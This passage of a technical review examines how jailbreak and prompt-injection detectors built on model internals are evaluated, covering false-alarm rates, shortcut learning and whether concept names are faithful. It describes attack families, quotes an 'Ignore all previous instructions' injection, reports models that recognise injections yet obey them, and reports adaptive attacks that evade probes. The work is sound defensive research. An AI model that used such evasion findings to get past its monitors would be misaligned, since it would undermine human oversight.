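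On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be real. For even half of its alarms to be real at the lower base rate, its false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.09%. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of benign data, since 1,000 benign inputs would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

### What happens on real users' prompts

Researchers usually set the threshold on benign prompts from a public dataset. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such thresholds still work on prompts from real users. The study covered four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals, plus one that only measures how improbable the text is, on four chat models and twelve families of attacks. The detectors don't use lens words, but they also need a threshold to turn a score into a decision.

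The team set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, a detector called MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. For a linear probe on Llama-2, for instance, the share of attacks caught, averaged over the twelve families, fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

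Some attack families went almost entirely undetected. One of them, SAA, puts a harmful request into a handwritten template and adds a suffix found by random search. On Llama-3, MTK separates SAA from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.918 but detects only 0.2% of these attacks at the 5% threshold.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 8% of benign prompts score higher than every attack, and the other 92% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of benign prompts misses every attack. In such cases, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the share of attacks detected. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA rises from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%.

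When false alarms were limited to 1%, no detector that uses the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC in the comparison, 0.962, but caught 17.4% of attacks at that limit.

MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Concept directions derived from labelled examples may well be just as sensitive to the choice of examples.

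### JBShield: a toxic concept and a jailbreak concept

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a jailbreak combines a harmful request with something that makes the model comply. It defines the toxic concept as the difference between harmful and benign prompts, and the jailbreak concept as the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts.

To get the toxic direction, they pair 30 harmful prompts with 30 benign ones at random, record the activation at each prompt's last token, and subtract. This gives 30 difference vectors $d_1, \dots, d_{30}$. The toxic direction is the vector $v$ of length 1 that maximises

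$$\sum_i \langle d_i, v\rangle^2,$$

so it captures as much of these differences as a single direction can. They find the jailbreak direction in the same way, from jailbreaks and harmful prompts.

JBShield subtracts the average benign activation from a new prompt's activation and takes the cosine similarity of the result with the toxic direction. It does the same with the average harmful activation and the jailbreak direction. It flags the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. Each threshold maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on the calibration prompts, which gives the two rates equal weight. When attacks are rare, however, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate affects far more prompts than a one-point drop in the detection rate.

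The team named the directions according to how it had sorted the prompts, and checked the names by multiplying the directions by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts gives "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical", which fit the name well. The toxic directions from jailbreaks match the name less convincingly. For SAA the top words are "sure", "Sure", "sorry" and "assured", and for an attack called Puzzler they include "bekan" and "pdata", even though the team had deleted unreadable characters from the lists.

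Across five open models and nine attacks, JBShield averaged 0.95 accuracy and 0.94 F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. The tests used equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts. If the errors were evenly divided between the two, JBShield would flag 5% of benign prompts. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, fewer than 2% of its alarms would then be real. The calibration for each attack included 30 examples of that attack. JBShield usually transferred quite well to attacks it hadn't seen, but its F1 fell below 0.2 on Puzzler.

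In one test, the team took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one, keeping the role-play wrapper. JBShield detected the toxic concept in only 23 to 79 of these prompts on three of the models, but in 692 on Mistral-7B and 686 on Vicuna-13B, or about 81%. On those two models, "toxic" seems to describe the wrapper at least as much as the request.

When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it can also add the toxic direction to the activations and subtract the jailbreak direction. This cut the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 2%. The directions therefore affect the model's behavior, whether or not "toxic" is the right name for one of them.

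### FrameShield: the goal and its framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) divide a prompt into its goal (what the user wants) and its framing (how the user presents it). They focus on fluent jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal and change only the framing. To get labelled examples, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts to change either the framing or the goal while keeping the other fixed. The resulting collection has 6,269 prompts.

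They then trained a small network to turn an activation into two vectors, $v_g$ for the goal and $v_f$ for the framing, without changing the language model. The training pulls the $v_g$ vectors of two prompts together if the prompts share a goal, and their $v_f$ vectors together if the prompts share a framing. It also discourages overlap between $v_g$ and $v_f$, and requires the two together to contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

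Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts and rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction. It then sets aside the directions that accounted for 80% of their original variation and measures how much of a new prompt's vector remains:

$$s(x) = \|z - PP^\top z\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the rescaled framing vector, measured from the benign average, and $P$ contains the directions that the detector sets aside. The detector flags a prompt as a jailbreak if its score exceeds the 95th percentile expected for benign prompts, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

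A high score thus means that a prompt's framing is unusual compared with those 1,200 prompts, and an eccentric but innocent request could also get one. The name "framing" is only partly accurate for $v_f$. On Llama-3-8B, a prompt's framing explains 22% of the variance in $v_f$, and its goal explains 18%. The goal vector matches its name better, since the goal explains 37% of its variance and the framing explains 18%.

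On the rewritten prompts, the version of FrameShield that selects its layer had accuracies between 0.74 and 0.94 on eight models. JBShield had accuracies between 0.59 and 0.75 on the same prompts, compared with 0.95 in its own tests. Some of the attacks in those tests were easy to spot, such as requests in Base64 or Zulu, whereas the rewritten jailbreaks are ordinary fluent text. FrameShield also had the advantage of a network trained on this collection.

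The choice of measure can change which detector ranks higher. On Mistral-7B, for the jailbreaks that served as the starting point for the collection, a FrameShield variant that uses the last layer has higher accuracy than JBShield (0.92 against 0.88) but lower F1 (0.64 against 0.88).

### From one transcript to a J-lens detector

The argument for using the Jacobian lens to detect prompt injections began with the audit of Claude Opus 4.5, where the readout on fabricated search results included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". This was a single transcript, which is not enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

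In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey of the security company Operant AI tested these six words quantitatively. They fitted lenses for two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and recorded when any of the words reached the top ten and how highly each ranked. They added a wider list of words for ideas such as faked authority, bypassing safety rules and stealing data.

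The test used readouts at up to four positions in the injected text, at the marker that opens the response, at a neutral "I" placed at the start of the response, and at the first 20 tokens of the model's actual response. A logistic regression then combined the hits, the ranks and some control readings into one score. The test therefore measures how well a trained classifier with lens words among its inputs separates attacks from benign inputs, not whether "fake" or "injection" appears in the readout.

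Because the detector uses response tokens, it can't block an attack before the model starts to answer, and some of what it detects may be the answer itself. One failed attack hid "Ignore all previous instructions" in some meeting notes, and Qwen replied that it couldn't fulfil requests to ignore safety policies. A lens applied to the start of that reply may well return words about attacks simply because the model is about to write them, in which case an auditor could learn as much by reading the reply.

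### Five detectors on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared the J-lens detector with four others:

- PIShield is a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained it to separate clean inputs from injected ones.
- Attention Tracker uses attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each decide separately which earlier tokens to draw on. It selects heads that turn away from the user's task under simple artificial attacks. Its score rises as these heads give more of their attention to the outside content and less to the task.
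- The Role Confusion detector uses a probe that distinguishes system instructions, user messages and tool results. It measures how much the outside content looks like a system instruction inside the model.
- Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, designed the exposure probe, which predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injection.

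Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign controls, all consisting of a trusted task followed by outside content. A language model judged whether each response had materially followed the injected instruction. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey computed AUROCs separately for successful and failed attacks, using the same controls for both.

| Detector | Qwen: all | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: all | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
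|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The overall figure is the mean of the other two, weighted by the number of attacks, because every attack is compared with the same controls. For the J-lens detector,

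$$\frac{800 \times 0.753 + 1200 \times 0.850}{2000} = 0.811, \qquad \frac{569 \times 0.519 + 1431 \times 0.788}{2000} = 0.711.$$

The overall AUROC therefore depends on how many of the attacks succeeded. If 40% had succeeded on Gemma, as on Qwen, the J-lens detector's overall AUROC on Gemma would have been 0.68.

Overall, the J-lens detector came second on Qwen and third on Gemma, where it nearly tied with Attention Tracker. On successful attacks against Gemma, its AUROC was 0.519, with a margin of error of 0.032, so it did no better than chance at telling them from harmless content. On both models, the J-lens detector and PIShield did worse on successful attacks than on failed ones, while the other three detectors did better on successful attacks.

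The study covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format. Gupta and Tembey adapted the detectors to that format, so the results don't show how well the original methods work. For example, they trained the exposure probe on an agent's tool calls and then applied it to single prompts. They report no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, and Tehabsim and colleagues show how much an AUROC can leave out. The controls share the attacks' format but contain different documents, so some of the separation could come from accidental differences in content.

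The attacks aren't a natural sample either, because Gupta and Tembey replaced some that failed with strengthened versions that worked. The strengthened versions add text that presents the planted instruction as authoritative. They make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 234 of the 569 (41%) on Gemma. The larger gap between the J-lens detector's results on Gemma may partly reflect how it responds to the added text.

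### Recognising an attack and giving in to it

Gupta and Tembey suggest that the detectors pick up two different things. The model easily recognises a blatant attack such as "Ignore all previous instructions" and then tends to refuse. PIShield and the J-lens detector would be responding to that recognition. A subtler attack leaves less trace of recognition but influences the answer more, and the other three detectors may be closer to measuring that influence. For instance, one successful attack on Gemma was an instruction, placed in a failed-login record, to act as a security consultant and extract exploitable details.

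This is plausible, but the exposure probe's results don't fully fit it. Like PIShield, the exposure probe is a linear probe trained to detect that an injection is present, using an activation from just before the response, yet it did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey fitted both PIShield and the J-lens detector, but not the exposure probe, to the same pairs of clean and injected inputs. The direction of the gap could therefore come from those training examples rather than from anything particular to attack words.

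Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, offer a cleaner test because they trained separate probes for the two questions. For each attention head, they measure how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the data:

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{instruction}}}{S_{\text{instruction}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

An existence probe, trained on clean and attacked inputs, detects whether an input contains an injection. A breach probe, trained only on attacked inputs, predicts whether the model will follow the injection.

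The existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested. When its score was used to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC dropped to 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. Certainty that an attack is present is therefore some evidence that it will work, but not nearly enough to predict it reliably. The perfect detection result is probably also partly due to an easy benchmark, since Attention Tracker scored 1.000 on it too, far above its overall results in Gupta and Tembey's comparison.

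Known-answer detection, a third method in their tests, shows the same distinction. It places a secret key in the prompt and flags an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. Its AUROC was 0.980 on Gemma2-2B, which fails to repeat the key when attacked, and 0.500 on Qwen3-8B, which still repeats it. The method therefore detects an attack only if it succeeds.

A filter that ignores this distinction can reject inputs unnecessarily. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts under the plainest instructions, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. A filter based on the existence probe rejected all 322, although the model would have completed the user's task. When Qin and colleagues rejected an input only if both probes flagged it, unnecessary rejections fell to 12.4%, and 1.6% of the 500 attacks got through and succeeded.

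An attacker who knows about the probes can be harder to catch. When the team optimised attack text to evade the breach probe, the combined filter caught 73.3% of successful attacks, down from 94.0%.

### A signal the model doesn't act on

The exposure probe provides the strongest evidence that a model can represent an attack and still obey it. Dong and colleagues built the probe using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools to carry out tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. They labelled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next, and trained linear probes to predict that label from the activation just before the model's first output token.

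Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, task types and agent instructions that were all absent from the training data. These figures are slightly inflated because the team reports the layer that did best on this same test data. The probes still transfer well. One trained on a single combination of task type, attack and instruction reached 0.944 on GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

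The team also had a language model rewrite attacks until they succeeded, and discarded those that never did. Without retraining, the probes separated the successful attacks from benign turns with AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. At least for these probes, a strong internal signal does not guarantee that the model will resist.

A follow-up analysis covered Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 turns that contained an injection the probe had detected. Gupta and Tembey report that the model explicitly recognised the risk in 47.0% of these turns but still failed to defend itself. In another 30.9%, its reasoning didn't mention the risk.

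If the signal is there but the model doesn't use it, a defence can. When the probe flagged an injection, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On a difficult set of attacks, this lowered the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage at every turn worked about as well against attacks (3.6%), but the model then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the probe determined when to insert it.

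These results don't show what the probe's direction represents, so the team wrote 128 candidate descriptions and asked each model, at the start of its reasoning, whether each was true of the current situation. They ranked a description highly if the model's answers rose and fell with the probe's score and predicted whether there was an injection.

The obvious name for a probe trained on injections, "Prompt-injection risk is present", didn't rank first for any of the eight models and ranked 87th for Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", though it scored only slightly higher than the obvious name (0.613 against 0.571). Both descriptions would fit nearly every attack in AgentDojo, but only the one about directives would also fit a harmless help page that tells its reader to answer in a certain format.

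## Why good separation does not show that the names are right

The exposure probe separates attacks from benign turns very well, but that doesn't show what it detects. Detectors built on named concepts have the same problem, which is easier to overlook because each score is already labeled with a word. A high AUROC is weak evidence that these names are right, because a trained classifier can separate the two classes using almost any large set of directions, whatever their names. The attacks and benign inputs in a test also usually differ in several ways at once.

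### A classifier can undo the naming

Put the concept directions into a matrix $A$ with one row per concept, so that $Ah$ is the list of concept scores for an activation $h$. A raw linear probe ignores the concepts and computes $w \cdot h$ for some trained row vector $w$. Now suppose that $A$ has full column rank. This means that its rows span the whole activation space, which takes at least as many concepts as an activation has numbers. The pseudoinverse $A^+$ then satisfies $A^+A = I$, and

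$$w \cdot h = w\,(A^+A)\,h = (wA^+)\,(Ah).$$

The vector $wA^+$ has one weight per concept. Whatever the concepts are named, a linear classifier with these weights gives every input exactly the same score as the raw probe, so the two have the same AUROC.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and only the first differs between attacks and benign inputs. We could name the direction $(1,1)$ "giraffe" and the direction $(1,-1)$ "teaspoon". The activation $(3,1)$ then scores 4 on "giraffe" and 2 on "teaspoon". Half the sum of these scores is 3, the activation's first number, and the same calculation works for any activation. A classifier trained on the two scores would therefore detect attacks as well as any linear probe.

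Anthropic's researchers report that the J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream. When they do, a classifier with access to every word's score (before the final rescaling) can reproduce any linear probe on the same activation. It could still do so if someone shuffled which word is attached to which vector.

The argument fails if there are few concepts. If the number of concepts $n is smaller than the number of dimensions $d$, the classifier can only produce probes that are weighted sums of the $n$ concept directions. Random directions capture on average $n/d$ of the squared length of $w$, or about 0.15% for six directions in 4,096 dimensions. However, activations rarely fill the whole space. If they vary mostly within $m$ dimensions, about $m$ random directions are enough for the argument to hold, but nobody knows $m$ in advance.

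It also fails if a researcher fixes the weights beforehand, for instance by adding the scores for "fake" and "injection". The detector then tests a single direction. The AUROC of a random direction is 0.5 on average, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2 and both versions are equally likely. Individual random directions can land far from 0.5, so a fair comparison uses many of them. A rule that needs no training, such as flagging a page if "injection" reaches the top ten, has the same advantage, because it uses no labelled attacks that could turn "giraffe" into an attack detector.

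The identity also shows only that suitable weights exist. A dictionary that happens to contain a direction close to the attack signal has an advantage when there are few training examples or a penalty on the number of concepts used. If ten named concepts do as well as 500 random directions, that is some evidence in favor of the dictionary.

### Random concepts in image classifiers

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, a frozen network turns a picture into an activation, and a projection turns the activation into scores for concepts such as "yellow belly" or "black crown". A final classifier then picks the bird species from these scores alone. This design is meant to let a person see from the scores why the model chose that species. A detector that classifies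 inputs by their lens scores has the same design.

The team replaced the projection with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, scaled each direction to length 1 and froze the result, so that only the final classifier, a single linear layer, could learn. They tested this on four image collections: two of everyday photographs, one of birds and one of synthetic pictures of simple shapes. As they added more random "concepts", accuracy rose toward that of the network without a bottleneck. Projections trained on real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

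Their explanation extends the algebra above. Suppose all activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $h = Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and a short vector $z$. If $P$ is a random matrix with at least $m$ rows, then

$$h = U\,(PU)^+\,(Ph)$$

almost surely. The classifier can rebuild the whole activation from $m$ meaningless scores, however many numbers the activation has. Real activations probably lie on something curved, for which the proof doesn't hold exactly. But a linear decoder did reconstruct them with less and less error as the team added random directions.

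Since accuracy can't settle whether the names are right, Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without it. A projection $\pi$ is faithful if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(h),\,c)\big],$$

where $c$ lists the concepts truly present in the picture, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error, and the average runs over pictures from the actual task. By this definition, the "striped" score has to follow stripes in the pictures where people will use it. The definition covers whether a concept has the right name, but not whether the network uses it.

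They checked several trained projections against this definition on the synthetic pictures, where they knew the true shape, color and texture of every object. They also replaced the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that works out the class from the concepts. Under this rule, a red striped square has to score highly on "red", "striped" and "square". CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO are vision models that can label pictures automatically.

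| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

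The trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule barely beats random guessing among the 36 classes, which would score 0.028. Concept accuracy is much higher, at 0.85, probably because any one picture lacks most of the concepts, so a labeller that nearly always answers "absent" is usually right.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two measures to replace task accuracy. The first is for concepts learned from different pictures than the task uses. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart by their activations. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, they take $2(1-2\varepsilon)$ as the distance between the sets, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. On the synthetic pictures, this distance correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. It requires no concept labels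 for the task, so someone who derives a "fraud" direction from short stories could use it to check how far the stories are from the web pages that a detector will run on.

The second measure is for automatic labels. Random labelling errors cancel out in training, as the third row of the table shows, but systematic errors don't. If a labeller outputs "boat" whenever water is present, the projection learns to detect water. The team therefore measures the correlation between labelling errors and activations. I find this measure less convincing. Grounding DINO has the lowest average correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), which is the reverse of their ranking under the fixed rule. The team notes that the size of the errors also matters, but both calculations require the true labels, and anyone who has those can check the names directly.

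### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Even a detector with very few concepts can separate attacks from benign inputs for the wrong reason if the two also differ in irrelevant ways. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary text, about 105,000 prompts in all, and merged two similar ones. Six of the resulting datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only benign ones. Here, recognising which dataset a prompt comes from is often enough to classify it. A probe could do well by learning that text formatted like the Enron emails is benign and text formatted like a certain jailbreak collection is malicious.

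Standard tests don't expose this, because the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin compared them with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the probe trains on all the datasets except one and is scored on the one left out. The AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

The Enron emails are the clearest case because none of them is an attack. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. The drop is harder to interpret for datasets of attacks, because the missing dataset may contain a kind of attack that appears nowhere else. Even a probe that had learned only genuine features of attacks would then have to extrapolate.

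Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% from the features of a sparse autoencoder. So the activations contain plenty of information about the source, but this alone doesn't show that the attack probe uses it. Better evidence is that the 16 directions that best identify the dataset contain 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, while 16 random directions contain about 0.4%.

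When Fomin deleted those 16 directions, accuracy on unseen datasets dropped by 1.75 percentage points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks through tools. Apparently some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks.

To find out which named features depend on particular datasets, Fomin retrained a classifier on autoencoder features without each dataset in turn. If $w_j$ is the normal weight of feature $j$ and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, the feature's retention is

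$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Retention is near 1 for a stable feature, near zero for one that loses its weight when some dataset is left out, and negative for one whose weight changes sign. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama (28%) counted as shortcuts, and 44% did on Gemma. The share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. Someone who named features by looking at the prompts that activate them could easily have given each of these six a name related to attacks.

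"Shortcut" may be the wrong word for some of these features, though. Six of them depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detects talk about passwords could lose its weight when Mosscap is missing, and "password" would still be the right name for it. Removing all 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on unseen datasets.

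### A banner full of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, drew banners with malicious instructions onto the screenshots that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses to operate websites. They then trained a linear probe on the model's internal state. On 20 browsing sessions that weren't in the training data, the probe separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

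They then kept the probe fixed and changed what the banner contained, while its position, font and color stayed the same.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banners against these |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separates gibberish from clean screenshots exactly as well as it separates attacks from them, so "banner with text in it" describes these results much better than "prompt injection" does. The text's meaning may also affect the score, since the malicious banner outscored the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 sessions. However, Li and colleagues used only five harmless instructions. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with gibberish is wide, from 0.327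 to 0.647, and the gibberish kept the attacks' punctuation and mix of characters.

In another part of the study, they hid instructions in the page's text or in a tool's reply, which made the prompt longer. A classifier with four inputs (the step number, the session's length, the prompt's length, and the increase in length over the clean version) had an AUROC of 1.000 on both kinds of attack. The probe, which had 107,520 inputs, reached 0.705 and 0.771.

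The perfect score follows from how they built the test, since the increase in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. A filter in actual use would have no clean version to compare with. The result therefore shows that a method could pass this test perfectly without detecting anything malicious, but not that the probe relied on length. When the team added harmless text of roughly the same length instead, the probe usually gave the harmless text the higher score (AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362 for attacks against harmless additions).

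Li and colleagues also retrained the banner probe on shuffled labels. It fitted the shuffled training labels perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.492 on the real test labels, so memorisation doesn't explain the original 0.998. This check can't detect a shortcut like the banner, because the banner is just as visible in the test data as in the training data. The team designed its other controls after seeing the 0.998 and presents the results as exploratory.

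### Which harmless inputs?

Li and colleagues first tried harmless banners with different colors, lengths and wording. The probe barely distinguished these from clean screenshots (0.537), which made it seem specific to attacks. They then drew matched banners, with harmless instructions in the attacks' color and font, and the same probe scored 0.993 on the same screenshots.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found something similar with plain text. They trained probes on two layers of Vicuna-7B to recognise harmful prompts. The probe on the earlier layer separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. It evidently responds more to a text's source than to whether the text is harmful.

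Attacks don't form a single group either. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for seven families of jailbreaks alongside several benign datasets. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including those from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The plots show only three dimensions, so groups that overlap in them could be separate in the full space. Dang and colleagues say the plots don't show whether the families share a safety direction.

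When a detector is tested against a mixture of benign sets, its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs against each set, weighted by the size of the set. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 against recipes and 0.60 against articles about computer security. Its overall AUROC is 0.95 if the mixture has nine recipes for every article, but about 0.80 if it has equal numbers of each. The overall figure can therefore hide a weakness that separate figures for each benign set would show.

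### Controls

Each control below rules out one explanation for a high AUROC. The last column applies the controls to the J-lens detector in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*.

| Control | What it can rule out | J-lens detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in place of the named ones | Any directions would do | Not reported |
| Random words, read through the same lens | Any words would do | Only as extra inputs |
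| Permuted labels | The classifier memorised its training data | Not reported |
| Benign inputs matched in length and topic | Length or subject explains the separation | Matched in format only |
| Whole datasets missing from training | The detector recognises the source | Not reported |
| Word list fixed in advance | Someone picked words to fit the test | Yes, for six words |

Every J-lens vector is weighted toward the strong channels of the averaged Jacobian, so even the vectors of random words may separate attacks better than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space. If the vector for "injection" separates attacks better than random directions but no better than the vectors of random words, the lens has found a useful part of the activation space, but choosing the word "injection" has not improved the separation.

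A single random list isn't enough for either test. Every random list has to go through the same training and the same choice of layers as the named one. With 99 random lists, a named list that is no better than the others has a 1% chance of coming first.

Fixing the list of words in advance matters because the vocabulary is large. In a test with 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs, the AUROC of a meaningless score has a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the scores of 128,000 words were all meaningless and independent, the best would reach about 0.68. The scores of real words are correlated, which makes the problem smaller, but a researcher who searches the vocabulary for words that separate attacks from benign inputs should expect to find some by chance.

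The fixed word list is the J-lens detector's strongest point. The list's six words come from the transcript of another company's model, so Gupta and Tembey couldn't have chosen them to suit their attacks. But the trained classifier also used the wider word list and the readings for some random tokens, which may have contributed to its AUROC. Comparing it with a detector trained on random tokens alone would show how much the named words add.

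Attacks and benign inputs share a format, so the prompt template cannot explain the separation, but the subject matter could. The benign examples that Gupta and Tembey print are a web request about a user account and an excerpt from Jordanian labor law, both unrelated to attacks. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source or type of attack may account for some of the scores of the three detectors that do better on successful attacks, and the same must be true of the J-lens detector.

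Gupta and Tembey fitted those three detectors on other material, so the detectors are less likely to have learned the quirks of this collection.

The algebra applies only loosely to the J-lens detector, because ranks and top-ten hits aren't linear functions of the activation. The detector therefore isn't guaranteed to match a raw probe, and on Gemma it fell well short of PIShield despite the same amount of training data. So on that model, the summary in words probably lost some of the activations' information about attacks. A modest AUROC is no better than a high one as evidence about whether the names are right, because "injection" could accurately name something that is present in only some attacks.

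### When a wrong name does no harm

A detector can be useful even if its names are wrong or it has none. Fomin tested the linear probe on unseen datasets, without needing to name its direction, and compared it with LlamaGuard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. At similar false-alarm rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for LlamaGuard), the probe caught 53.1% of the prompt injections hidden in outside content, while LlamaGuard caught 27.4%. LlamaGuard was far better on plain harmful requests.

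A human reviewer may need a name, though, to understand why a detector flagged a page. The usual explanation lists each concept's contribution, which is its weight times its score. In the example with "giraffe" and "teaspoon", the contributions for the activation $(3,1)$ are 2 and 1. If we add a third direction, $(1,0)$, named "fraud", a classifier that gives it all the weight has a contribution of 3 from "fraud" and 0 from the other two. Both classifiers give the same total for every activation, so they flag exactly the same pages, but their explanations would lead an investigator to look for different things.

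When there are more concepts than dimensions, as with the J-lens vocabulary, infinitely many sets of weights produce identical scores. Which set training produces depends on technical details, such as a penalty on large weights. Since the scores are identical, testing the detector's accuracy cannot show which set gives the right explanation.

Fomin tried to improve such explanations by multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention, so that features tied to one dataset count for less. This changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, while the classifier and its alarms stayed the same. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new lists more accurate, but how often the lists changed suggests that an analyst shouldn't put much trust in the old ones.

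A correct name also helps predict where a detector will fail. If the probe of Li and colleagues is an injection detector, it should ignore a cookie notice and catch an instruction in a tool's reply, whereas a text-banner detector should do the opposite. The study's results on matched banners favor the second name. The signals for different kinds of injection also seem to have little in common, since a probe trained on the two kinds of text injection did no better than chance on banners (0.512).

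Attackers who adapt to a detector are a harder case. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a middle-layer probe that separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. They then searched for combinations of fluent sentences to put before each harmful request until the probe's score looked benign. The probe blocked none of the resulting prompts, even though each still contained the harmful request word for word.

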